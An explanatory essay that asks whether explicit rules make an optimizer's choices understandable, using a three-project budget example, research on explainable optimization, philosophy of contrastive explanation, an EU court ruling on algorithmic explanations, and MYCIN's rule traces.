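# Explaining why an optimizer chose one solution: are explicit rules enough?

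## What an optimizer does and what people ask about its answers

Mathematical optimization selects the best option from a set of alternatives, subject to stated conditions. Delivery firms use it to plan routes, hospitals to schedule operating rooms, and relief agencies to decide where to store supplies before a disaster. A person first writes the problem as a *model*, a formal statement of the decisions to be made, which answers are acceptable, and what makes one acceptable answer better than another. (A neural network is also called a "model", in an unrelated sense.) A *solver*, a general-purpose program with nothing about deliveries or hospitals built into it, then computes an answer from the model. "Optimizer" is a loose name for any system of this kind.

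Anyone with access can read an optimizer's model line by line, so people often call optimizers transparent. But reading the model may not tell a user why the system returned one answer over all the others.

A model consists of variables, which stand for the decisions; constraints, which every acceptable answer must meet; and an objective, which is the quantity to maximize or minimize. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) uses the planning of a university degree as one of its test cases. The variables record whether a student takes a given course in a given semester. The constraints cover requirements such as credits and prerequisites. The objective is to minimize the distance between the skills the student ends up with and the skills a chosen job requires.

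A *solution* is an assignment of values to the variables. It is *feasible* if it meets every constraint, and *optimal* if it is feasible and no other feasible solution does better on the objective. Some problems have many optimal solutions, and some have no feasible solution.

Solvers find solutions through search and deduction. In search, a solver tries a choice, follows it up, and backs out if it leads nowhere. In deduction, it works out what the constraints force once some choices are in place. Freuder (2017), in *Explaining Ourselves*, notes that constraint solvers generally use both, and that a record of the search makes a poor explanation because it mostly consists of things that did not work.

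Automated planning is closely related to optimization. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) defines a planning problem by the possible states, the available actions, and the cost of moving from one state to another by an action. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to the goal, and the optimal plan is usually the one with the lowest total cost. For a delivery robot, a state might be where the robot and the parcel are, the actions might be "pick up", "drive to the shop" and "put down", and the goal is any state with the parcel in the shop. Planning uses different terms from optimization, but in both, a program picks one solution out of a great many, and the user may have expected another.

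### Three projects and a budget of 10

Suppose a user has a budget of 10 and three candidate projects. Project A costs 6 and is worth 10. Project B costs 5 and is worth 8. Project C costs 5 and is worth 7. The user must fund each project fully or not at all, and wants the greatest total worth within the budget.

The model needs three variables, x_A, x_B and x_C, each equal to 1 if the user takes the project and 0 otherwise. All of it fits on three lines:

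- maximise 10x_A + 8x_B + 7x_C
- subject to 6x_A + 5x_B + 5x_C ≤ 10
- with each variable equal to 0 or 1

Computer scientists call this a knapsack problem, after a hiker who must decide what to pack under a weight limit. Three yes-or-no decisions allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different sets of projects:

| Projects | Cost | Worth | Within the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | yes |
| A | 6 | 10 | yes |
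| B | 5 | 8 | yes |
| C | 5 | 7 | yes |
| A and B | 11 | 18 | no |
| A and C | 11 | 17 | no |
| B and C | 10 | 15 | yes |
| A, B and C | 16 | 25 | no |

Five of the eight are feasible, and the best of the five is B with C, worth 15.

The optimizer has left out A, even though A has the highest worth of the three projects and the highest worth per unit of cost, about 1.67 against 1.6 for B and 1.4 for C. Anyone who ranked the projects by either measure would put A first, so the user asks, "Why not A?"

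With the table in view the reason is plain enough. A uses up 6 of the budget, the remaining 4 buys nothing, and A alone is worth 10. B and C are both worse bargains, but together they spend the budget to the last unit. Someone who works greedily, taking the best-looking project first and then whatever else still fits, stops at A. (Greed by worth per unit of cost would give the right answer if the user could buy part of a project. The all-or-nothing condition is what breaks it.)

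People seem to prefer greedy answers. In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) showed 73 online participants pairs of optimal solutions to small packing problems and asked which was easier to understand. Participants tended to prefer the solution closer to what a greedy packing method produces. They also preferred tidily sorted displays and containers with simple contents. Since both solutions were optimal, the experiment does not show how people react when the greedy answer and the best answer differ, as they do over A, but the preference seems unlikely to disappear in such cases.

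*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), a study of questions about plans, traces them either to a difference between the user's model and the system's or to the limits of somebody's reasoning. Either could lead the user to ask "Why not A?" in the same words. The user may believe the budget is 11, in which case A with B would be affordable and worth 18. Or the user may have the right budget but not have noticed that A leaves 4 units of it unused.

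### What "the rules" can mean

"The system followed its rules" is a true but ambiguous reply to "Why not A?", because "rules" could mean the model, the steps the solver took, or the reasons people had for writing the model as they did. Each of these answers different questions.

The model defines what counts as a good answer, so the user can compare any sets of projects with it. A with B is ruled out because it costs 11, and A alone is worth 10, while B with C is worth 15. Freuder describes constraints as a declarative way of expressing needs, in contrast to rules. A constraint is a condition on the answer and contains no instructions for reaching it, whereas an if-then rule such as "if the applicant is under 18, refuse" does contain an instruction. Tracing an optimizer's decision back to its model therefore checks the answer but doesn't show how the system reached it.

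The solver's steps record that route and help answer questions like "How do you know that nothing beats 15?" and "Did the search finish, or did it run out of time?" Freuder mentions users who want some assurance that a solution is optimal, which the model alone does not provide. The steps are also the only way to explain how a tie was broken. Suppose the list had a fourth project with exactly the same figures as C. Pairing B with either project would be worth 15, so the model would rank the two pairs equally, and the choice would depend on the order in which the solver tried them. That would accurately explain why C won, but the fourth project's sponsor could do nothing with the explanation. Ties are not unusual. Pegler and colleagues were able to generate packing problems with at most nine items, each problem having at least two optimal solutions, and they collected no more than 100 solutions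 per problem.

The *rationale* consists of people's reasons for putting a given constraint, number or objective into the model. A user might ask why the budget is 10, who decided that A is worth 10, whom it is worth that much to, or why they cannot pay for half of A this year and half next year. The model contains the figure 10 but no reason for it, and the solver would work just as well with 9 or 40.

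In practice the rationale is often hard to find. For *It Was a Magical Box*, Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025) interviewed 15 people who build optimization models. The interviewees struggled to document assumptions and trade-offs, and often relied on ad hoc notes or one-off presentations that could easily go missing as a project changed. An analyst who works in transportation said that "99% of the time, something was not included in the model", and that the customer would point out the omission only after seeing a solution. When that happens, a user who asks "Why not A?" may have spotted a mistake in the model, and an explanation that follows the model faithfully will repeat that mistake.

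Sometimes a person wants only the rationale. In *Explainable Optimization*, Aydın, Birbil and colleagues (2026) describe a patient whose operation is delayed because a trauma case has taken the only available anaesthetist. The constraint "one anaesthetist, one operation at a time" explains the delay mechanically, but in their view the patient needs to hear that the hospital followed a clinical priority rule, and why that rule is defensible. They also divide the people around an optimizer into the owner of the model, the operator who uses it daily, the person it affects, and the body that oversees it. An operator such as a dispatcher might ask, "Will this route fail if traffic increases by 15%?", and can get an answer by changing the travel times in the model and solving again. A nurse who asks "Why was I assigned this shift?" could want any of the three kinds of explanation.

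In *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) sort the questions people ask reasoning systems into four types: what the reasons for an answer are, why something else is not the answer, whether different information would change the answer, and what they could do to get the answer they want. Questions of the second type, such as "Why not A?", are called *contrastive questions*. Lera-Leri and colleagues give a typical example from degree planning: why does the system recommend a course on cybersecurity instead of one on computational finance?

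Software can already answer many such questions by going back to the model. *OptiChat* (2025) describes a system that lets people question an optimization model in ordinary language. One sample user asks whether a plant could still meet demand if regulators cut its carbon dioxide limit by 10%, so the system changes that number and solves again. Another asks why the plan includes neither a steam boiler nor a furnace, so the system adds a constraint requiring at least one of them and solves again. Users learn from this what follows from the model, but not whether the emissions limit or the price of a boiler was right.

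Researchers do not quite agree on how much the solver's steps matter to ordinary users. Chakraborti and colleagues argue that explanations of the algorithm mainly serve the people who design and debug it, and that end users typically care more about explanations based on the model. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) repeats the point. For *Assessing stakeholder perspectives on the explainability of AI solutions*, Heider, Albrecht and colleagues (2026) surveyed the production planners for one manufacturer's German plants, a team of only 11. The planners' answers only partly fit this view. All 11 said that good ratings on the relevant measures would be enough when repairing a schedule after a late delivery, provided the system described the solution and explained the ratings. Yet eight also asked for a detailed description of the algorithms, and nine had a high or very high interest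 in learning why the search had found nothing better. Nine also wanted everything about the search to fit into a tooltip.

Those answers make sense given the software. The company intends to plan daily job orders with methods that look for good schedules within a fixed time and do not guarantee the best one. A planner who knows this has good reason to ask whether the search stopped too early. The planner would have much less reason to ask if a solver had proved its answer optimal and the planner trusted the proof.

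### Each new project doubles the list

With three projects, the user can read the whole table. Each additional project doubles its length, because every existing set can appear with or without the new project. Ten projects give 1,024 sets, 20 give 1,048,576 and 30 give more than a billion. A person checking one set per second without stopping would need 12 days for 20 projects and 34 years for 30.

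A single if-then rule does not grow like this. The rule "reject any project that costs more than 5" excludes A because of its cost alone, however long the list of other projects is. Whether the optimizer chooses A depends on the rest of the list. If C, the least attractive of the three projects, is removed, A becomes the best choice, since A is worth 10 and B only 8. If C stays and a project D that costs 4 and is worth 6 is added, A and D together cost exactly 10 and are worth 16, so the optimizer chooses A. Nothing about A changes in either case, so inspecting A alone cannot explain its rejection.

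The growth also changes what a user is asking with "Why not A?" Chakraborti and colleagues call the alternative that a questioner has in mind a *foil*, and they point out that a question about one missing action has many foils, namely all the plans that contain it. With three projects, four of the eight sets contain A. Three are over budget and the last is worth 10, so listing them answers the question completely. With 30 projects, more than 500 million sets contain A, although the question is the same and the model still fits on three (longer) lines.

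*A Framework for Inherently Interpretable Optimization Models* (2022) points out that, for a large class of problems, a computer can quickly check whether a given solution is feasible and how good it is, whereas an optimizer has to find that solution in an exponentially large space. For B with C, the check takes two additions, which show that the set costs 10 and is worth 15, but not whether some other set is worth 16.

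Engineers face the same gap even with models they understand well. *Interpretable Optimization* (2025), a review, gives the example of planning power transmission networks. Planners may know the physics in the model very well and still be unable to tell from the finished plan which new lines relieve congestion and which make room for renewable generation. Finding out takes separate analyses and considerable expertise.

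Solvers use deduction to discard many sets at once, so they don't have to check a billion of them individually. Once A is in, for example, only 4 units of budget remain, so a solver can drop every set that adds B or C to A without looking at any of them. This makes large problems solvable, but not easy to follow. Aydın and colleagues remark that a delivery driver's route may come out of thousands of algorithmic iterations, which nobody involved could trace in their head.

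In *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity*, participants answered yes-or-no knapsack questions, which ask whether any set within the limit reaches a target value. They were right 78% of the time on average, with individual scores from 48% to 95%, while guessing would give about 50%. Finding the best set is harder. Only a minority of participants managed it in an experiment by Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*. The problems had 10 to 12 items, according to the review *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, so there were at most 4,096 possible sets. A computer added up the values and weights, and participants almost never used all of the five minutes they had for each problem. Murawski and Bossaerts report that those who found the best set appeared not to realise it.

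## The claim that explicit rules make a system understandable

The idea that a rule-based system explains itself goes back at least to the expert systems of the 1970s, such as MYCIN, a medical program that could show which rules had led to a diagnosis. Companies still use the idea to sell software. The language-software company expert.ai argues for it in the blog post *The Best Part of Symbolic AI* (2022). *Symbolic AI* works with explicit knowledge, such as rules and vocabularies, whereas a neural network works with learned numbers. The company calls explainability "a natural by-product of symbolic AI" and business rules "an infallible means of issuing explanations". It reasons that users can always trace a result back to the rules behind it, and that the same rules give the same answer every time. The post's example is a chatbot, but the description fits an optimizer just as well.

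*Towards understanding the logical reasoning of AI models*, an article from the Berlin AI research institute BIFOLD, makes a more careful version of the claim. Its example is a rule for taking an umbrella if it is raining and you want to go outside. When rules are that short, people can understand the reasoning just by reading them. BIFOLD adds that symbolic systems scale poorly, and that people mainly use them where reproducibility, transparency and control matter more than predictive performance.

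Optimization experts tend to take the claim for granted. In *A Framework for Data-Driven Explainability in Mathematical Optimization*, Aigner, Goerigk and colleagues suspect that researchers have neglected explanation partly because experts already consider optimization models interpretable. Many experts also trust the algorithms, which researchers have developed over decades.

Even Gurobi, which sells a solver, is more cautious. Its *Defending Your Model* says that an optimization model is not too hard to interpret, because people write it by hand and tie each element to something real, such as the weekly capacity of a machine. But a solver combines many interacting techniques, and Gurobi concedes that explaining each one does not explain how the solver reached its result.

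### What rule-based systems offer as explanations

*Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, July 2026) reviews 273 studies that combine neural networks with symbolic methods. Its toy examples show what researchers offer as an explanation once they have rules. The table adapts five of these examples.

| Form | Simplified example | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| If-then rule | If the patient is over 60 and smokes, the risk is high | A condition that is enough for the result |
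| Path through a decision tree | Cholesterol above 240, then blood pressure above 140, so high risk | The tests that led to the result, in order |
| Logical constraint | Every pregnant patient with diabetes counts as high-risk | Whether the result meets the condition |
| Path through a network of facts | The patient has diabetes, and diabetes raises the risk of a complication | A chain of named facts |
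| Program trace | Add 2 points for a fever and 1 for a cough, and answer yes at 2 or more | Steps the user can replay |

Some explicit rules help answer contrastive questions. A patient who asks "Why high risk and not low?" can see from the path through a decision tree that a blood pressure of 140 or less would have led down another branch.

Constraints help much less. Stan and colleagues point out that when developers train a neural network to respect constraints, a record of satisfied constraints shows that the network complied but not how it works inside. Similarly, in the example of the three projects, "the answer respects the budget" is true of B with C, but also of A alone, B alone, C alone and no projects. Adding that B with C has the highest worth of these five options singles it out, but the user then has to trust the comparison or redo it.

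The review also found that few of the studies tested their explanations on people, so researchers have mostly assumed that these forms help.

### The argument and where it can fail

Written out in full, the claim is an argument:

1. Every step the system takes applies an explicit rule.
2. People can read each rule.
3. Anyone who can read each step can follow the whole.
4. So the user understands why the system made its choice.

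A system that includes a neural network doesn't apply explicit rules at every step. In some of the systems that Stan and colleagues reviewed, a neural network first turns raw input, such as an image, into symbols, and explicit reasoning starts after that. If the network mistakes one object for another, the system will apply its rules correctly to the wrong symbols. Optimizers have a milder version of this problem. The solver's steps are explicit, but the value of 10 assigned to A may come from a forecast or a guess.

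Whether people can read the rules depends on how the rules are written. Stan and colleagues write that "symbolic form alone does not guarantee interpretability". They argue that interpretability depends on notation, size and presentation, including whether the names mean anything to the reader. The budget constraint 6x_A + 5x_B + 5x_C ≤ 10 is easy to read for anyone who remembers school algebra. It would be harder if the variables were called x_17, x_18 and x_19, and harder still if it were one of 4,000 such constraints.

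The argument is weakest where it moves from reading each part to following the whole. A decision tree ten tests deep can have 1,024 end points, even if every test is as simple as "cholesterol above 240". Stan and colleagues expect that such a tree could overwhelm a layperson, and they cite the old finding that people can hold about seven items in working memory. With an optimizer, people also have to follow the search. As the power-network example in *Interpretable Optimization* showed, planners can know a model well and still be unable to explain the plan it produces.

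All three premises hold for a patient person with the eight-row table, who can confirm that B and C together are the best set within the budget. But if that person wants to know the rationale, such as why the budget is 10, they still have no answer.

### What the claim gets right

The claim is true for a few optimization problems. Aigner and colleagues give the example of choosing a fixed number of items at the lowest total cost. The best choice is the cheapest items, so the cost of the most expensive item chosen is enough to explain every acceptance and rejection. The same would be true of the projects if each cost 5. The budget would then buy two, the optimizer would choose A and B, and the answer to "Why not C?" would be that C is worth 7 and a project had to be worth at least 8 to be chosen. That explanation would be just as short with a thousand projects. But with the real costs, no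 cut-off on worth can explain the choice, because the optimizer rejected the project that is worth most. Mathematicians can certify that an answer is optimal for many other problems, but Aigner and colleagues say these certificates are typically as hard to understand as the solution itself.

Explicit rules also have benefits that don't depend on the user understanding the choice. They can be inspected. If a lending system contains a rule that refuses everyone in a certain postcode, a reviewer can see it and object, whereas the same pattern inside a neural network might go unnoticed. Inspection has limits, though. Stan and colleagues note that a bank can ban postcodes from its model and still use them indirectly through property values. Explicit rules also help with audits, because for each decision a system can log the version of the rules, the input, the time, and which rules fired or which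 constraints were active. Stan and colleagues match such logs to the record-keeping duties in the EU's AI Act.

A third benefit is reproducibility. The same model with the same data always has the same best value, but a solver that stops after a fixed time may return a different answer on a faster computer.

The most useful feature of an explicit model is that people can query it. *Interpretable Optimization* contrasts classical optimization with methods that only score candidate solutions and never need the problem's structure written out. When the structure is written out, software can use it to build explanations, but according to the review this potential "remains largely untapped". So at least someone with a solver and some training can check an explicit model and query it. That is very valuable, but it doesn't mean the user understands the choice, and most of the benefit goes to specialists.

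### What it takes to understand a choice

In van Fraassen's (1980) influential philosophical account, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so nobody can judge an explanation without knowing the question. He divides a why-question into three parts: the *topic*, which is the fact to explain; the *contrast class*, which is the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind, including the topic; and the *relevance relation*, which determines what kind of reason would count as an answer.

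*Explanation's Many Contrasts* takes up van Fraassen's example "Why did Adam eat the apple?" The questioner may want to know why Adam ate it rather than throwing it away, or why Adam was the one who ate it. Adam's hunger might answer the first question but wouldn't help with the second.

"Why not A?" is ambiguous in the same way, since the questioner may mean A alone or A with B, and the optimizer rejected the two for different reasons. The relevance relation also matters, since the questioner may want a reason from the model, the solver's steps or the people who set the budget. Critics have objected that van Fraassen doesn't adequately limit which reasons count as relevant, so a bizarre reason might pass as an explanation. That objection has some force for software, where "The solver tried B first" may be true without answering most users' question.

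The philosopher Peter Lipton, who worked on why some true causes fail to explain, gives the example of a fire in *Making a Difference*. Oxygen and a spark both caused the fire, but normally only the spark explains it. In the projects example, the budget of 10 is often like the oxygen. It shaped the result, but A alone and B with C both fit within it, so it cannot explain why the optimizer chose one over the other. The relevant difference is that A leaves 4 units unspent, and no project costs 4 or less. The budget does explain why the optimizer didn't choose A with B, since together they exceed it.

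*The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions*, a discussion note that Cambridge University Press put online in 2022, contains the objection that a question with a contrast is, properly understood, equivalent to a question about a plain statement. "Why B with C rather than A?" would then just ask why the optimizer chose B with C and did not choose A. For an optimizer, though, the two questions differ in practice. Explaining why it chose B with C requires showing that this set beats every other feasible set, and with 30 projects there could be about a billion. Explaining why it chose B with C rather than A requires comparing only two sets.

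The comparison is easy only if the user can name an alternative. Aigner and colleagues doubt that people usually can in complex domains, where a planner may wonder how a finished plan came about without having an alternative in mind.

The philosopher Alison Hills ties understanding why something is so to abilities. People who understand can put the explanation in their own words and work out what would follow in a similar but different case. Someone who has only memorised "B with C is worth more" can repeat the reason but can't explain it or apply it to a new case.

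The computer scientist Tim Miller brought much of this work into AI. Aydın and colleagues adopt his warning that the experts who understand a technical system best may not be the best judges of whether its explanations are useful to others. This warning applies to the assumption that optimization models are interpretable by nature, because experts may find the models interpretable when other people do not.

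### Four tests

These ideas suggest four things to check before saying that a user understands an optimizer's choice:

- The user can say why the optimizer did not choose a particular alternative.
- The user can predict how the choice would respond to a change in the problem.
- The user can notice when the model is wrong.
- The user can contest the decision or act on it.

Contrastive theories of explanation lead to the test about alternatives, and Gurobi points out that it has only three possible answers: the alternative breaks a constraint, it is allowed but worse, or it is equally good and the solver happened to return the other solution. A with B breaks a constraint, and A alone is allowed but worse.

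The test about prediction comes from Hills's point about similar cases, and it is harder to pass than it looks. With a budget of 10, the optimizer chooses B and C. With a budget of 9, B and C together would be too expensive, so it would choose A alone. With 11, it would choose A and B. Few people would guess from reading the model that A is chosen at 9 and 11 but not at 10, although the model fully determines these results.

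The remaining tests have more to do with what people use explanations for. To notice that a model is wrong, the user needs knowledge from outside it. Suppose someone typed 6 for the cost of A when the true price is 5. At the true price, A and B together would cost 10 and be worth 18, so the optimizer's answer would be a mistake. The readable model helps here because anyone who knows the price can see that the 6 is wrong. It helps much less when the model leaves something out, because no line shows the omission.

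More transparency may even hinder people. Stan and colleagues cite experiments with 3,800 participants in which people who saw a transparent model were worse at detecting and correcting its sizable mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process.

In Gurobi's example, the optimizer has scheduled an employee called Amy for five days in a row, and she asks why. The company adds a rule that nobody works more than four shifts in a row and solves again, and the cost of the roster rises from 480 to 487. This passes the test about alternatives, because Amy now knows that a gentler roster was possible but cost more. She can also contest the decision by arguing that a day off is worth an increase of about 1.5%. But the model cannot determine whether she is right, and the answer is only useful to her if somebody with the power to change the roster will listen.

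A user can pass some of these tests and fail others. The sponsor of project A may know exactly why A lost but have nobody to appeal to. Another user may spot a wrong price at once but be unable to predict what the optimizer will choose after the correction.

### Different people need different answers

Which test matters most depends on who is asking, and each of the four roles that Aydın and colleagues distinguish needs something different. *Model owners*, who design or commission the system, need to check that it captures the real situation and to see where they could improve it. *Operators*, such as dispatchers, need to know whether a plan will hold up and which constraints are driving it. *Affected people*, such as drivers and patients, want to know whether a decision was fair and what they could do about it. *Overseers*, such as regulators and auditors, need evidence that the system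 followed the rules that apply to it. Each of them could ask a different question about the three projects:

| Role | Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Must we really fund each project fully or not at all? | Knowledge from outside the model |
| Operator | Will this choice hold if B costs 1 more? | Solving again: no, B with C would cost 11, and A alone would be best |
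| Affected person (sponsor of A) | What would have got A funded? | A change to A's figures: a cost of 5 would do it |
| Overseer | Did every sponsor face the same rules? | The model, the data and the records of past rounds |

All four could read the same three-line model, and none would find their answer written in it.

The roles are only a starting point, because an operator satisfied with a visual summary on a normal day may want every constraint in detail when something has gone badly wrong. Aydın and colleagues also argue that analysts' standard tools mostly serve the people who build models. Shadow prices, for instance, which give the rate at which the best value changes as a limit is loosened, mean little to a nurse questioning her shift.

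Some of the decisions that Aydın and colleagues discuss can be explained with hardly any mathematics. If a driver expects Route A and gets Route B, "Route A is affected by road construction today" is enough, and it also shows that the system hasn't ignored the driver's experience. Disaster relief is harder to explain. An optimizer may hold back some supplies in case a second disaster follows. Model owners will ask how the planners weighted the possible disasters, while aid agencies and governments will ask whether a preference for efficiency disadvantages vulnerable people. Survivors who can see full warehouses may think the authorities have abandoned them, and a constraint that says "keep 20% in reserve" would do little to change their minds. They need to know when the supplies will come and how to ask for help. Aydın and colleagues make a good case that these groups need different explanations,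 but they rely on illustrative cases and do not test which explanations would meet those needs.

### The EU ruling on algorithms as explanations

In the European Union, whether an algorithm counts as an explanation is also a legal question, which the Court of Justice answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator in Austria had refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a customer, known in the case as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weighting. An Austrian court found that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at her score. The information she had received even showed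 her to have very good credit.

A court in Vienna then had to work out what information the company owed her. The expert it appointed thought she needed at least her own data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

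The Court of Justice, however, held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. A company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The court reasoned that people cannot properly exercise their right to contest automated decisions if they don't understand the reasons for them.

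This is close to a legal rejection of the argument that someone who can read every step understands the choice. An optimizer's model is a kind of formula, and a record of the solver's work describes every step in detail. The match is not exact, because the judges objected to explanations that are too long or too hard to follow, and a three-line model might be neither. They also did not give companies a general right to keep their formulas secret. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

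Stan and colleagues argue that explicit rules meet the spirit of "meaningful information" more readily than the usual scores for how much each input mattered. For a rule as short as "over 60 and smokes", they are probably right. But their checklist for such decisions includes readable summaries of the rules and a stated reason for each decision, which someone has to produce in addition to the rules.

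The ruling covers only decisions about a person that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The choice among three projects would not normally qualify, and a hospital roster might not either if a manager reviews it and can change it.

The judges suggested that, for credit scoring, it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Aydın and colleagues see a risk in such explanations, because a rejected job candidate who is told that a younger person would have got the job learns the reason but cannot change it. The Vienna expert's list of the data behind CK's score included her date of birth and sex. If either had tipped the score, the company could have told her so in one sentence. She would have had grounds for a complaint, but she still could not have got the phone contract by changing anything about herself.

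## Rule traces in expert systems

An *expert system* is a program that gives specialist advice by applying rules collected from human experts. MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on infections and the drugs to treat them with. Its designers gave it an explanation facility because they expected doctors to accept advice more readily from a program that could explain it. MYCIN is a good test of the argument that explicit rules provide understanding, because it drew its medical conclusions from if-then rules that it could display in English.

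### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

Under one of MYCIN's rules, a negative gram stain (a laboratory test) and a round shape counted as "strongly suggestive evidence" (0.8, where 1 means certainty) that an organism was *Neisseria*.

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify the organism behind an infection, it gathered the rules that could identify it and checked their conditions. If a condition had not yet been determined, MYCIN made determining it a new goal with its own rules. This continued until the program reached something it had to ask the doctor. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN recorded this process as a tree of goals. Each entry held the question or rules that MYCIN had tried, whether each rule had succeeded, and if not, why not.

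MYCIN's explanation facility read this tree of goals and rules. Whenever MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY, which the program took to mean "why do you want to know?" It then displayed the goal one level up and the rule that connected that goal to the question. Typing WHY again moved up another level. HOW moved down the tree, from a conclusion to the rules and answers behind it. The programmers didn't have to write these explanations by hand, because they had built every rule from a library of 60 standard components that software could translate into English.

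In one consultation, about a patient called J. Smith, MYCIN's question 23 is whether Smith is a "compromised host", meaning someone whose defences against infection are weak. The doctor types WHY three times before answering:

| WHY | What MYCIN wants to find out | The rule it displays |
|---|---|---|
| First | Whether Smith is immunosuppressed | 343: if Smith is not a compromised host, Smith is definitely not immunosuppressed |
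| Second | Whether Smith has received steroids | 395: if Smith is not immunosuppressed, Smith has definitely not received steroids |
| Third | Which organisms are causing the infection | 543: this is bacterial meningitis with only circumstantial evidence, so if Smith is receiving steroids, there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas* (0.1) |

The doctor can now see that a vague question about Smith's general condition may affect which bacteria to treat, and answers NO. MYCIN then infers from rule 343 that Smith is not immunosuppressed and from rule 395 that Smith has not had steroids, so rule 543 does not apply. If the doctor later asks whether MYCIN considered steroids, it reports that the fourth condition of rule 543 was already false. Further questions lead back through rule 395 to question 23.

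In another consultation, the doctor asks HOW MYCIN established that an organism can grow with or without oxygen. MYCIN displays rule 27, which gave a certainty of 0.8 to that conclusion and 0.2 to the organism being unable to grow in oxygen. When the doctor asks HOW it established the gram stain, MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a particular decision, so it could already answer some contrastive questions. It looked up the rules that would have led to that decision and reported what had blocked them.

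A program in this style could handle the three projects with two rules. The first excludes any set of projects that costs more than the budget, and the second excludes any set that is worth less than another affordable set. If the user asked why A was excluded, the program would display the second rule, with B and C worth 15 together and A worth 10. Asked why B and C were affordable, it would give their total cost of 10 and the budget of 10. Asked where the budget came from, it would reply "You said so." This is a decent answer to "Why not A?", but it doesn't include the rationale.

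### What the rules left out

MYCIN did well in formal evaluations of its advice, so William Clancey, who had joined the project in 1975, tried to use its rules to teach medical students through a tutoring program called GUIDON. The explanation facility helped students surprisingly little. According to Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, one cause was that typing WHY could only show which rule the current goal appeared in and what that rule drew a conclusion about. A student who typed WHY at rule 543, hoping to learn why steroids point to *E. coli*, would have been shown the next higher goal instead.

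Clancey's simplest example is a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under 8. The drug builds up in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule mentions neither the process nor the harm. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled that as a newcomer he knew what every word in the rule meant but could not understand why it was correct. People could read each of MYCIN's rules, as the transparency argument requires, but reading a rule only enabled them to apply it.

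The missing reason matters most in unusual cases. A doctor who knows that the rule against tetracycline exists to prevent discoloured teeth may decide to break it for a child with a life-threatening infection. Someone who knows only the rule cannot tell whether breaking it would risk the child's teeth or the child's life. Clancey also describes a San Francisco Bay Area outbreak of a type of meningitis among people who had not travelled to the San Joaquin Valley, where the organism normally lives. Abnormal winds had carried it to them. An expert can work that out by reasoning about how people become infected, but MYCIN could not do so from its rules.

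The reasons missing from MYCIN's rules were hard to supply. When Clancey's team asked doctors to justify rules they believed and followed, the doctors very often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. Experts skip the intermediate steps because those steps rarely change from one patient to the next. It is also unclear where a justification should stop, since fully explaining the tetracycline rule soon requires the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey's answer is that an explanation satisfies people once it reaches something they already know. Most readers are content with "it discolours the teeth" because they already know why people don't want black teeth.

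The trace also could not explain the order of MYCIN's questions. In one consultation, the questions covered, in order, surgery, neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, hospital-acquired infection, two ear and throat conditions, removal of the spleen, and burns. A student would naturally look for a method in this sequence.

The order of conditions within a rule partly determined the order of the program's questions. Rule 535 connects alcoholism with certain bacteria, and it lists "older than 17" before "alcoholic" so that the program doesn't ask about a child's drinking. That is a sensible reason for the order, but the rule itself shows only a list of conditions that must all hold.

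The rest of the order had no reason behind it. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. Rule 535 came before rule 543, so the program considered alcoholism before steroids. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) calls this order "completely arbitrary". The true answer to "Why did you ask about alcoholism first?" was that somebody had entered that rule earlier. This doesn't help a student, just as a solver's tie-break doesn't help the sponsor of a losing project. No rule determined the order of the steps, although each step applied an explicit rule.

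### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into layers around each rule. For the steroids rule they look like this:

| Layer | What it contains | For rule 543 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | A plan for ordering goals and hypotheses | Look for factors that widen the range of possible diagnoses |
| Structure | Categories that connect the plan to medical facts | In bacterial meningitis, weak defences suggest unusual organisms |
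| Support | The reason the rule holds | Steroids impair the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection |

MYCIN's strategy and structure were partly there, buried in the order of conditions. The support was not there at all.

To show what support could add, the researchers wrote a program that restated the evidence in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a typical infection: an organism enters the body, travels, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, it explained that alcoholics are compromised hosts and can breathe in secretions that carry organisms from the mouth and throat to the lungs. The reader still had to know how the bacteria got from the lungs to the brain.

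Clancey's team then rebuilt the rules as a new system, NEOMYCIN, to make the strategy explicit. Its general rules, such as "if there are unusual causes, then pursue them", could apply to any disease. When a low white cell count was relevant, it first asked more broadly whether the patient was a compromised host, as a doctor would. The team spent many hours consulting the people who had written the original rules, because the purposes of individual conditions were hard to reconstruct. The modellers whom Lawless and colleagues interviewed four decades later had similar trouble documenting their assumptions.

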